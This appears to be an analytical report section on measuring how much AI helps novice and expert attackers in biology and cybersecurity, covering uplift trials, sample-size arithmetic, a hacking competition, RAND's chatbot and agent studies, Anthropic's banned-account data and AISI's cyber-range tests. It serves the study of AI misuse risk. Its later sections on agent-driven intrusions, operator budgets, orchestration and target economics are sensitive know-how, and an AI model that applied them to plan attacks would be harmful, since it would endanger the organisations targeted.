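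One of Zhang and colleagues' tests shows how much the comparison condition matters. For a virology design exercise of up to 13 hours, they gave both groups the published paper describing the underlying method. The internet-only group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing over the paper removed most of AI's advantage, since finding it would have been much of the work. That is plausible, but the exercise was also flawed because the participants' instructions left out a required section.

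So the studies are consistent with each other. Mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' answers to hard biology questions but gave them at most a modest advantage in carrying out the work. Neither result is a good estimate for late-2026 models, which are considerably more capable.

### Novice or expert as the yardstick

Zhang and colleagues also compared novices who had AI with trained experts who had only the internet. On two of the tests, one about troubleshooting virology experiments and the other about handling human pathogens, the scores were:

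| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only | AI novices ÷ other novices | AI novices ÷ experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 5.4 | 1.25 |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 4.0 | 1.33 |

On two tests, novices with AI scored four or five times as high as novices without it, but only 25 to 33% higher than experts. On a third test, about molecular biology techniques, novices with AI scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%.

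Comparing novices who have AI with unaided novices measures uplift. Comparing them with experts tests whether AI brings a novice up to a level that used to take years of training, which might matter more to a government worried about how many people could attempt something dangerous. The result of the expert comparison can also sound alarming when the uplift is small, if the novices were already close to the experts, or reassuring when the uplift is large but the experts are still ahead.

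The expert baseline was also lower than it sounds, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while novices had up to an hour and a half. On the virology test, novices with AI beat the experts but still got 72% of the questions wrong. All the comparisons with experts come from the written tests, which only ten of the study's 57 participants took. The other 47 worked on programming tasks. Some participants already had experience in testing language models, so the biology novices weren't always new to AI.

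A third possible reference is the AI model working alone, and comparing against it suggests that novices can lower the model's score. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, almost twice the score of novices with AI. The novices often failed to get the models' best answers or didn't trust them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI beat the best model by 27.8% to 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of those questions posted in full online, which may explain part of the novices' lead.

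### When working without AI becomes unusual

Both biology trials needed a group to work without AI, which is getting harder to arrange and less realistic. A novice attacker in late 2026 has a chatbot on his phone, so the no-AI group represents people who are now rare. This problem shows up in the data in several ways.

The most obvious problem is that people break the rule against using AI. Participants in a drug trial can't usually get the drug elsewhere, but, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, people in an AI trial can use a commercial chatbot after hours. If many do, the trial will make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose the true success rates are 5% without AI and 17% with it, and a quarter of the no-AI group secretly use it and get the full benefit. That group's rate rises to 8%, so the measured difference shrinks from 12 points to 9, and the ratio from 3.4 to about 2.1.

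Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the computers they provided and asked the internet group afterwards whether anyone had used them. Four people said they had, 65 said they never had, and seven gave no answer. If all seven had used AI, the total would be 11 of 76, or 14%. Excluding the four who admitted it didn't change the conclusions. Some people may have lied about breaking the rules, but cheating by 14% of the group couldn't hide a very large effect.

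Zhang and colleagues logged every use of AI on their platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. They argue that most people on the written tests had little reason to cheat, because they were hourly staff with no bonus for good answers. Responses from the AI group were also about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists, which would be less likely if many people in the other group were pasting in chatbot text too.

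Automated labelling of participants' responses applied the label "LLM refusal" at least once to 22% of participants in the no-AI condition, close to the 25% in the AI condition. People who weren't using a language model shouldn't have met a refusal. The labels may be unreliable, since the researchers had asked the no-AI group how AI might have helped, and some people worked under both conditions at different times. Researchers who find a pattern like this should check the original responses.

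Participants who follow a no-AI rule can also be exposed to AI, because search engines now print AI-written answers above their results and websites carry AI-written text. Zhang and colleagues told their no-AI group to use a plain search view, and Hong and colleagues blocked the AI summaries. Both steps make the comparison cleaner but less like the internet a real novice would use. If researchers leave the summaries in, the no-AI group's score will tend to rise from one year's trial to the next, and uplift will seem to fall even if the models keep improving.

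Some people refuse to take part in trials because they don't want to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that runs trials of AI with software developers, found a significant increase in developers who declined for this reason, and thinks this probably makes its estimate of the time saved too low. For example, suppose half of 100 developers would save 40% of their time with AI and the other half would save 10%, for an average of 25%. If 40 of the developers who would save 40% decline, the average among the remaining 60 is 15%.

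Researchers can look for this problem by recording how many people refuse during recruitment and asking them why. Another warning sign is a measured benefit that falls while models get better, though the cause isn't always clear. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. People can also drop out once they learn they won't have AI, but there is no sign of that in Hong and colleagues' trial, where 64 people in each group attended enough sessions to count as having followed the plan.

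A trial can also err in the other direction and overstate how much AI has added. Someone who has relied on AI for two years may have forgotten how to work without it, or never learned. If so, they would score lower in the no-AI group than a similar person would have in 2022. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most laboratory trials will recruit college students who already know AI systems, so this bias could become common. One sign of it would be a no-AI group that does worse than similar groups did before chatbots existed.

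A no-AI group is still the right choice for measuring how much difference AI has made since some earlier date. To judge a new release, researchers should add a group that uses the best model people can already get. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time without AI, 14% with a free downloadable model and 17% with a new commercial one. AI as a whole adds 12 percentage points, but the developer of the new model controls only three of them.

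By the usual formula, a trial needs about 2,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting those three points, the difference between 14% and 17%. It needs only about 100 per group to detect the difference between 5% and 17%. As the comparison becomes more realistic, a trial of Hong and colleagues' size is less likely to give a conclusive result.

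## Running trials with people who stand in for real actors

Researchers who want to measure AI uplift for ransomware gangs or state hackers have to use stand-ins, people who are willing and legally able to do the same tasks. Gang members have no reason to show researchers how they work and could be arrested if they did, and state hackers work in secret. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one. They described how studies of malicious or highly capable attackers have to rely on students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ from those of the real attackers.

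Students are the easiest to recruit, and some resemble novice attackers. Company staff are also convenient. All the subjects in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), an early test of whether language models help people hack, worked for Meta. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many real attackers, and that people with security clearances may have expertise that attackers lack.

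The closest legal match for a skilled criminal is probably a professional "red teamer", whom organisations pay to attack their networks as a test. But red teamers are scarce and expensive. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR3* (2025) describes an experiment in which IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, observed 20 of them for two eight-hour days each. The experiment studied how attackers behave, not AI uplift. Most studies are more limited. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) surveys experiments in which people attacked protected software, and finds only three that used professional experts in that field and only five that lasted a working day or more.

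### What the stand-ins lack

The most obvious difference is motive. A gang that expects $1 million from a ransom will keep going after a bad day, but a student on a flat fee may stop when the work gets tedious. If an AI model's only effect were to keep bored participants from giving up, a trial would show uplift, but the gang would gain nothing because it would have kept going anyway. Researchers can't easily check how persistent real attackers are either. *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025), which used college students, notes that there is no known way to find out why a real attacker stopped.

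Stand-ins also have less time than real attackers, who could spend weeks preparing. A trial that lasts a few hours leaves out the time to learn the subject without AI, which makes AI look more useful, and the time to learn to use AI well, which makes it look less useful. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

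A gang member can turn to colleagues for help, but most trials test people who work alone, partly because participants who talk to each other can pass on what they learned from the AI. To measure a group's uplift, researchers would have to recruit whole groups and give AI to some of the groups, which would make the trial much larger.

Finally, stand-ins attack only the machines that the researchers provide, in the ways that the researchers allow. A real intruder might instead buy a stolen password or trick an employee over the phone. If he would have got in that way without AI, a model that helps him exploit a software flaw adds little, and the trial overstates his uplift. The rules can also make a trial understate uplift, because a participant whose chatbot refuses to help usually has to manage without that help, while a criminal can switch to a model without safeguards.

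These errors go in both directions, so researchers can't correct for them by adding a fixed margin to the result. A trial also covers only the routes its designers included. As one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

### RAND's trial of lower-skilled attackers

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants belonged to two skill tiers, novices and technical participants, and some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity. Only half of the participants could use AI.

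The tasks covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each covering a complete operation. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants had eight hours for the challenges and used the models as chatbots, so a human had to carry out the attack. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

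| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from AI in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI compared with no AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |

The estimated gains were larger for novices in both comparisons, which is consistent with skill-levelling. But the estimates of uplift in completing the chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed. (A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.) Aguirre and colleagues therefore say there is limited evidence that AI helps people complete a whole operation, or that novices gain more from it.

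The harder chains had a floor effect, so they provide little evidence about which tier would gain more from a better tool. RAND later re-tested the same challenges with AI agents and got a very different result, so the trial is evidence about 2025 chatbots, not about what a novice can do now.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and contrast it with "execution" uplift, which is a boost at every step. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue.

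A large gain in onboarding can produce only a small gain in the final result. Suppose a chain has four steps, and 40% of novices complete the first without AI. Half of those who reach each later step complete it, so 5% finish the chain (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If AI raises success at the first step to 70% but doesn't change the success rates at later steps, 8.75% finish. The gain is 30 percentage points at the first step but less than 4 at the end, so a trial that recorded only finished chains would probably miss the effect.

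Competitors report something similar. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a newer player at a 2026 contest who met an unfamiliar restriction on the code an exploit could use. An AI assistant named the type of restriction and pointed to a relevant technique. The player didn't get the flag, but kept working on a problem they would otherwise probably have given up on.

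How much this matters for security depends on how much skill and motivation each contribute to RAND's mixture. Basic skills would help any beginner. Motivation would help a curious teenager who might otherwise lose interest, but it would add little for someone already determined to attack a former employer. The trial doesn't separate the two, so its onboarding gain is better evidence about casual attackers than about determined ones.

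Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a query, and about a fifth of the AI group (16 people) needed three or more follow-ups after a refusal. Aguirre and colleagues say that refusals made participants less efficient. Refusals belong in a trial about a novice with an ordinary chatbot, but the same trial would understate the uplift for a criminal group that uses open models. Refusal rates can also change during a study. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was preparing a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests.

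### How many people a trial needs

An insignificant result could mean that AI made no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect one. For success rates of p0 without AI and p1 with it, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard for significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%:

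n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

A trial needs about 196 people with AI and 196 without it to detect a doubling of the success rate, which most people would consider a large effect.

RAND's trial had 157 participants. If the two tiers were the same size, each had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. The table shows the smallest rise from a 10% baseline that trials of different sizes would have an 80% chance of detecting.

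| Number in each group | What the number represents | Smallest detectable rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | RAND's 157 people, if they had worked in gangs of six | 10% to about 55% |
| 39 | One skill tier in RAND's trial, if the tiers were equal | 10% to about 35% |
| 55 | Half of 110, the median sample in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed | 10% to about 31% |
| 78 | Both of RAND's tiers together | 10% to about 27% |
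| 196 | The calculation above | 10% to 20% |

The formula is only approximate for groups as small as 13, but that row shows why researchers rarely run trials on whole gangs. Six people who work together and succeed or fail together count as one result.

In groups of 39, RAND's 18-point gain for novices amounts to seven people, and its 5-point gain for technical participants amounts to two. RAND's summary of the trial reports these gains but not the underlying success rates, which affect how uncertain the gains are. For example, if 12 of 39 novices completed the easiest chain without AI and 19 of 39 completed it with AI, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. AI could then have had no effect on novices or more than doubled their success rate.

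The comparison between the tiers is even less certain, because it combines the errors of four groups. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 28% for novices and from 50% to 55% for technical participants. To detect that 13-point difference in gains with 80% power, a trial would need about 366 people in each of the four groups, almost 1,500 in all. RAND's result is a reason to investigate skill-levelling further, but very weak evidence that AI helps novice hackers more than technical ones.

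A trial in which nobody succeeds is also weak evidence of safety. If none of 39 novices with AI completed a hard chain, the true success rate could still be about 7%. If 10,000 similar people tried, about 700 would succeed.

Other trials have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift. If each group had four people and the trial simply counted successes, the standard exact test would give a significant result only if everyone in one group succeeded and everyone in the other failed, so the trial's result is hardly evidence that there was no uplift.

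*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would then take about 333 people per group instead of 196. The stricter level reduces false alarms, but in a trial that can't recruit more people, it also makes real uplift easier to miss, which may be worse than a false alarm when the result informs a safety decision.

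Researchers need fewer participants if everyone works both with and without AI, because each person is then compared with themselves. *Helpful or Harmful?*, the trial with freelance developers, uses this "crossover" design and needs only 60 people to detect a medium-sized effect. But the order has to vary between participants. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, everyone worked without AI first, so they could apply what they had learned to the AI stage. The sessions were only two and a half hours long, so people who overran in the first stage had less time for the second. Practice would make AI look more useful and the lost time would make it look less useful, and researchers can't separate the two effects using the data.

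Even when a crossover trial varies the order of conditions, someone who learns a technique from an AI model in the morning still knows it when they work without AI in the afternoon. This raises their unaided score, so the measured uplift is too low. Crossover trials therefore suit quick tasks better than long ones that teach people something.

A small trial can still show where people get stuck and what they ask the AI, if someone watches them work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that there is no objective way to find an optimal study size, but that this doesn't make small studies sufficient.

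### One competition and two opposite stories

Hacking competitions attract far more people than most trials. Hack The Box's NeuroGrid, held over 72 hours in November 2025, had 36 challenges in nine areas of security. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that directed AI agents, counting only teams that attempted at least one challenge. Its main results by final ranking are:

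| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI ÷ solve rate without | Speed with AI ÷ speed without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | Not stated |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The advantage of AI-assisted teams shrinks towards the top of the ranking when measured by solve rate, but grows when measured by speed. Mitchell reported the competition under a headline about AI boosting elite teams and hindering rookies. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covered the same competition, but reported that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams and narrowed as skill increased. Readers who saw only one of these articles could come away with the opposite view of whom AI helps most from those who saw only the other.

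Mitchell also presents 1.4 and 4.1 as ratios of challenges completed, but in Hack The Box's report they are ratios of speed. Elite teams with AI did not complete four times as many challenges as those without it. The best human-only team solved all 36, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

Human teams near the top had little room to improve their solve rate, but they could still get faster. The falling ratio for solve rates may therefore be mostly a ceiling effect, and it doesn't show that AI is less useful to experts.

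Whether the AI-assisted teams were faster or slower depends on the kind of average. Hack The Box compared median times and found AI-assisted teams 43% faster overall. Help Net Security says they were marginally slower on average, and Mitchell says the lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than similar human-only teams. These could all be true. Suppose three human-only teams solve a challenge in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and three AI-assisted teams solve it in 1, 2 and 9. The AI-assisted teams are faster by the median (2 hours against 3) but slower by the mean (4 against 3), because one team got stuck. According to Mitchell, weaker teams with AI often got stuck in unproductive loops.

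The figure of 3.2 also depends on how Hack The Box averaged its results. It calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, so a challenge that hardly anyone solves counts as much as one that many teams solve. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 3% of the time, while human-only teams solve them 20% and 0.5% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 6, which average 4, but the AI-assisted teams solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team.

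The ratio also depends on whether teams that solved nothing are counted. More than half of the human-only teams never completed a challenge, compared with just over a quarter of the AI-assisted teams. Among teams that completed at least one, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. Some of the teams with no solves may have looked at one challenge and left, in which case the 3.2 ratio would partly reflect how seriously teams took the contest. Others may have tried hard and failed because they lacked help, and leaving them out would hide a real benefit of AI. The data don't show how many teams were in each group.

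None of these ratios is a very reliable measure of uplift, because the teams chose whether to compete with AI, and people who can connect an agent to a hacking platform may be unusually skilled. Hack The Box did not assign teams to conditions at random, although it calls the event the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind.

Another problem is that Hack The Box defined elite teams by their final position, which AI could affect. A middling team that reached the top 5% because of AI counts as an elite AI team, although it might have finished far lower without AI. To measure how much AI helps elite teams, Hack The Box would have had to rank them by earlier results. If it took the top 5% of each group separately, the elite AI result also comes from only six teams.

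Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, and in its report it advises employers to invest in training at every career level. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the company chose which comparisons to highlight. NeuroGrid is good evidence that teams with agents can do very well in competitions, but it is weak evidence about which attackers gain most from AI.

### A study of one novice

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a single student for almost a year. She used Cybersecurity AI, an open-source framework that connects language models to hacking tools, mostly with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After practising on other challenges, she attempted five from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. The researchers compared her results with the online survey responses of 29 people who had tried the same challenges.

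She solved four of the five challenges. One took her four hours, compared with a survey average of 7.7, but another took her seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8. The framework couldn't use a debugging program properly on the second of these, so she had to do part of the work by hand. She gave up on the fifth challenge after 20 attempts and ten hours. On every challenge, she tried more approaches than the average respondent and spent less time on each approach.

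One participant said that before the study she hadn't known how or where to start. The framework gave her an overview and broke the work into smaller steps, which fits RAND's idea of onboarding uplift.

The study can't show how large that uplift was, because she never attempted comparable challenges without AI. The survey respondents can't serve as a no-AI comparison group, because more than half of them used AI in some form. They also chose to respond and reported their own times, and each challenge had between four and 18 respondents.

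She was also an unusual novice, with about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems. Schachner and Wachter acknowledge that those skills may explain how quickly she adapted. She is one of the study's two authors, and the other supervised her thesis and analysed her reflections. The framework's developer gave them early access and support. The study shows that someone with an IT background can get started with such a tool, but not that the teenager with a search engine could.

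### Checking whether a stand-in is good enough

No stand-in matches a real attacker in every way. These questions help identify the differences that matter:

- What can the stand-in do without AI? A short practical test before the trial is better than a job title or the word "novice". It would have shown that the Austrian student knew far more about computers than most beginners.
- Does the stand-in have the attacker's time, colleagues, tools and access to models?
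- How much has the stand-in used AI? Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest measuring this at recruitment and balancing it between the groups, or training everyone first. Training suits a trial about an attacker who already uses AI, but not one about a newcomer.
- Does the stand-in get stuck in the same places? If participants fail because they run out of hours, and the real attacker would fail because he can't spread through a network, the trial is testing the wrong obstacle.
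- Could the trial have detected the smallest gain that would change a decision? If not, a null result shouldn't change it either.

Records of real attacks can help with the question about obstacles. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. About 67% had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. A trial that tests only lateral movement would therefore poorly represent the typical account, though it might suit a study of the most dangerous ones.

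Researchers shouldn't judge the match by counting techniques. The least skilled of those attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, because AI can supply techniques that its user doesn't understand. IT-Online reports that the stage of an attack at which someone uses AI is often a better sign of how dangerous they are. These records are also biased, since they cover only people whom Anthropic caught and could study in detail.

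Even a poorly matched sample can be useful if researchers record each participant's background. Suppose 90% of a trial's novices study computer science and gain 20 points from AI, while the other 10% gain 2 points. The average gain is 18.2 points. If only 10% of real novice attackers have that computer science background, reweighting the results to match them gives an average of 3.8 points. This method requires enough people in the smaller group, though, and 10% of a group of 39 novices with AI is only about four people.

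The direction of a mismatch matters as well as its size. Suppose participants used a chatbot that often refused, and AI still raised their success rate by 30 percentage points. The refusals would be no reason to dismiss the result, because a real attacker with an unrestricted model would probably gain at least as much. If the same trial had found no gain, the refusals would be a good reason not to call the model safe.

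## Describing the operator when the AI does the work

For RAND's re-test, Sperisen and colleagues gave AI agents the challenges that people had earlier attempted with chatbots. They used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, including the harder ones that almost no one had solved. Running the models on the whole set cost less than $20.

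The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and a person stepped in only when processes hung. Someone in that position is an operator, the person or group that directs an agent and pays for it. An operator's unaided ability may have little effect on the result.

### What RAND's re-test can't separate

RAND changed the model and the way of using it at the same time. Suppose a novice's chance of finishing a hard attack chain were:

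| | Used as a chatbot | Used as an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 model | 1% | 20% |
| 2026 model | 10% | 95% |

RAND's two studies correspond only to the 1% and the 95%. If the 2025 model had reached 90% as an agent instead of 20%, RAND's results would have been the same, but restricting new models would achieve little, because anyone with an old model and a free agent framework would already have most of the ability, whereas at 20% the restriction would help a lot. Running the older models in Claude Code would do much to settle the question.

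The operator also changed, because RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves. They knew the challenges had solutions and could recognise a hung process. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible, given how simple the prompts were, but they didn't test it on novices. They grant that some non-technical people may find the tool daunting to install and run, though a chatbot can help with that.

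In at least one run, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target. This saved time and money, so some of RAND's figures may be lower than they would have been on fresh targets. Similarly, if a company only partly cleans up an intrusion, the next operator could need less money to get back in.

### Why skill matters less

Someone who attacks with a chatbot's help has to understand its answers, type the commands, notice when something goes wrong and ask a better question. A beginner can fail at any of these steps. An agent does most of these steps itself, so the operator's skill matters mainly when the agent gets stuck.

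A simple model makes the point more precise. Let a be the chance that the agent completes a step alone, and h the chance that the operator can complete the step if the agent fails. Then:

chance of getting through one step = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − h)

Suppose h is 20% for a novice and 90% for an expert, and the attack has five independent steps.

| Agent's chance of completing a step alone | Novice finishes the attack | Expert finishes the attack |
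| --- | --- | --- |
| No agent | 0.03% | 59% |
| 50% | 8% | 77% |
| 95% | 82% | 98% |

The expert is about 1,800 times as likely as the novice to finish without an agent, but only 1.2 times as likely with the best agent.

The quality of the agent also determines who gains more. The 50% agent adds 18 percentage points for the expert and 8 for the novice, while the 95% agent adds 38 for the expert and 82 for the novice. Two careful trials with the same participants and tasks, run a year apart, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about skill-levelling.

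### What to record about an operator

Budget determines how long an agent can run and how many attempts the operator gets. Companies charge for models by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found that the model's performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. Extra attempts also help, because an agent that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, if the runs are independent. Runs against a real company might not be independent, because a failed attempt can alert the security staff.

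An operator also needs a model that will do the work. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that downloadable models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten. Downloadable models are much cheaper to run, and nobody controls access to them. An operator limited to them in December 2026 therefore has roughly the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had between May and August. The entry for model access needs a date, because the same words will describe a much more capable operator a year later.

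Agents change which targets are worth attacking. An operator who wants money will attack if the chance of success times the payoff is greater than the cost. Suppose an intrusion takes a professional ten hours at $100 an hour and works half the time. Attacking any target worth less than $2,000 then loses money on average. If an agent has the same chance of success and costs $168, the break-even value falls to $336. A small accounting firm could become a worthwhile target even though no attacker has become more skilled.

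The operator's patience matters because agents can take a long time. Help Net Security reports that on AISI's hardest simulated network, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. An operator who gave up after eight hours, the time limit in RAND's trial, would have abandoned at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs.

Finally, an operator has to be able to use what the agent obtains. Control of a company's network is worth little to someone who can't tell which files are valuable, find a buyer or collect a ransom without being traced. An agent might help with some of this, but tests that end once the agent controls the network don't measure whether it can.

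These traits can separate people who would score the same on a skill test. Suppose there are two beginners who can't write code. One has $50, a consumer chatbot and a grudge against a former employer. The other has $20,000, a downloadable model on rented hardware, a list of 5,000 small firms and a partner who has collected ransoms before. The second beginner is far more dangerous, although neither could break into anything unaided.

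### The case that skill still matters

Skilled operators may still get more from the same agent. AISI suggests that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve results on its simulated network. An expert is better able to provide the software and the steering. Experts can also choose a useful goal, an advantage that researchers can easily overlook when they write the agent's goal themselves.

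A trial that records only whether the attack succeeds won't measure some of the expert's advantage. Suppose an expert notices dead ends early and halves the cost of each run, from $168 to $84. If the agent nearly always succeeds, the expert and the novice get the same score, but the expert can attack twice as many companies for the same money. In Hack The Box's competition, too, elite teams with AI had their largest advantage in speed.

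Expertise probably also matters more against active defenders, because an expert knows better which actions will attract attention and when to stop. Because RAND's targets were passive, its re-test is good evidence that skill matters less against undefended machines with known kinds of flaw, but much weaker evidence that it matters less against a bank with a security team. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and note that tests of attackers alone don't measure how much AI may be helping defenders.

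### Anthropic's banned accounts

Data on 832 accounts banned by Anthropic provide another check on whether skill still separates attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave each account a score from 0 to 100 for its activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Up to 35 points were for the threat the person posed, including intent and technical skill; up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm; and up to 30 for actual or potential impact.

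The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute part of the rise to low- and mid-skill people using models during live operations, not just to prepare for them.

Skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. The correlation between them was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the other components. The number of attack techniques was also weakly correlated with the risk score, at 0.27. That fits IT-Online's report that the least and most skilled of these attackers used similar numbers of techniques.

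The clearest example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group behind it compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, while several accounts rated low risk used more. Guru and colleagues think orchestration explains the difference. The group had built software that let Claude carry out long stretches of the operation alone, while people set the strategy and directed the final removal of data.

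They conclude that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates low-risk from high-risk attackers. This is only partly convincing, because building orchestration software takes technical skill, and so does knowing which decisions to leave to a human. The low correlation may also partly result from how skill was measured. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who gives an agent a one-line goal may look much like a beginner who does the same.

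The scores don't measure uplift as defined here, because Anthropic doesn't know what these people could have done without Claude. Guru and colleagues also state that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. That may explain why people who used only the chat interface had about the same risk scores as those who used agent tools, even though agents did far better than chatbot users on the challenges in RAND's re-test. A person with harmful aims can score highly for what they ask a chatbot to do, whether or not they could carry it out.

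Because the data cover only people Anthropic caught, they leave out attackers who evaded detection and those who used only downloadable models or other companies' products. Better detection alone could produce the rise in risk. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk people misuse Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 20% of each group, or 200 and 100 people, so 33% of the banned accounts are higher-risk. If it still catches 20% of the low-risk group in the second half but 51% of the higher-risk group, the share rises to 56% without any change in the attackers.

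Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56%. They also point to a shift toward requests that make sense only for someone already inside a network. This supports their view that behaviour changed, but better detection of serious attackers would also find more such requests. The rise is therefore suggestive, but not a reliable estimate of how fast attackers in general are becoming more dangerous.

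### Attacks in late 2026

By the time Guru and colleagues published, the orchestration software was becoming easier to get. The attackers NCSC has reported since September 2026 used existing frameworks instead of building their own. A beginner who installs a free framework gains part of the spying group's advantage, but not its judgement about whom to attack or what to take.

News reports also link agents and other AI tools to attacks on governments. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions left some of the department's online services down for days.

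"AI-assisted" is too vague to identify an operator, since it could mean that a professional used a chatbot to polish an email or that a beginner left an agent running overnight. Investigators could improve these reports by publishing how many organisations the attacker targeted, how long the intrusion took, which kind of model was involved and what the attacker did after getting in. An intruder who gained full control but took nothing of value may have had a good agent and little idea of what to do next, or may have been interrupted.

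### Simulated networks without defenders

AISI runs agents on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for testing attackers or defenders, to measure how far the agents get alone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two ranges. The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

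The results below for The Last Ones come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on AISI's tests. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of successful runs on Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
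| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a twelfth run ended early because of a technical fault) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck, since chance would produce one at least that large more than a third of the time. The jump on Zero Energy is much too big to be luck. Even so, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

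Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI says the two Astra models conducted original security research, which it had not seen models do in its earlier tests. This is further evidence that an operator doesn't need to supply the expertise, at least on a network like this one.

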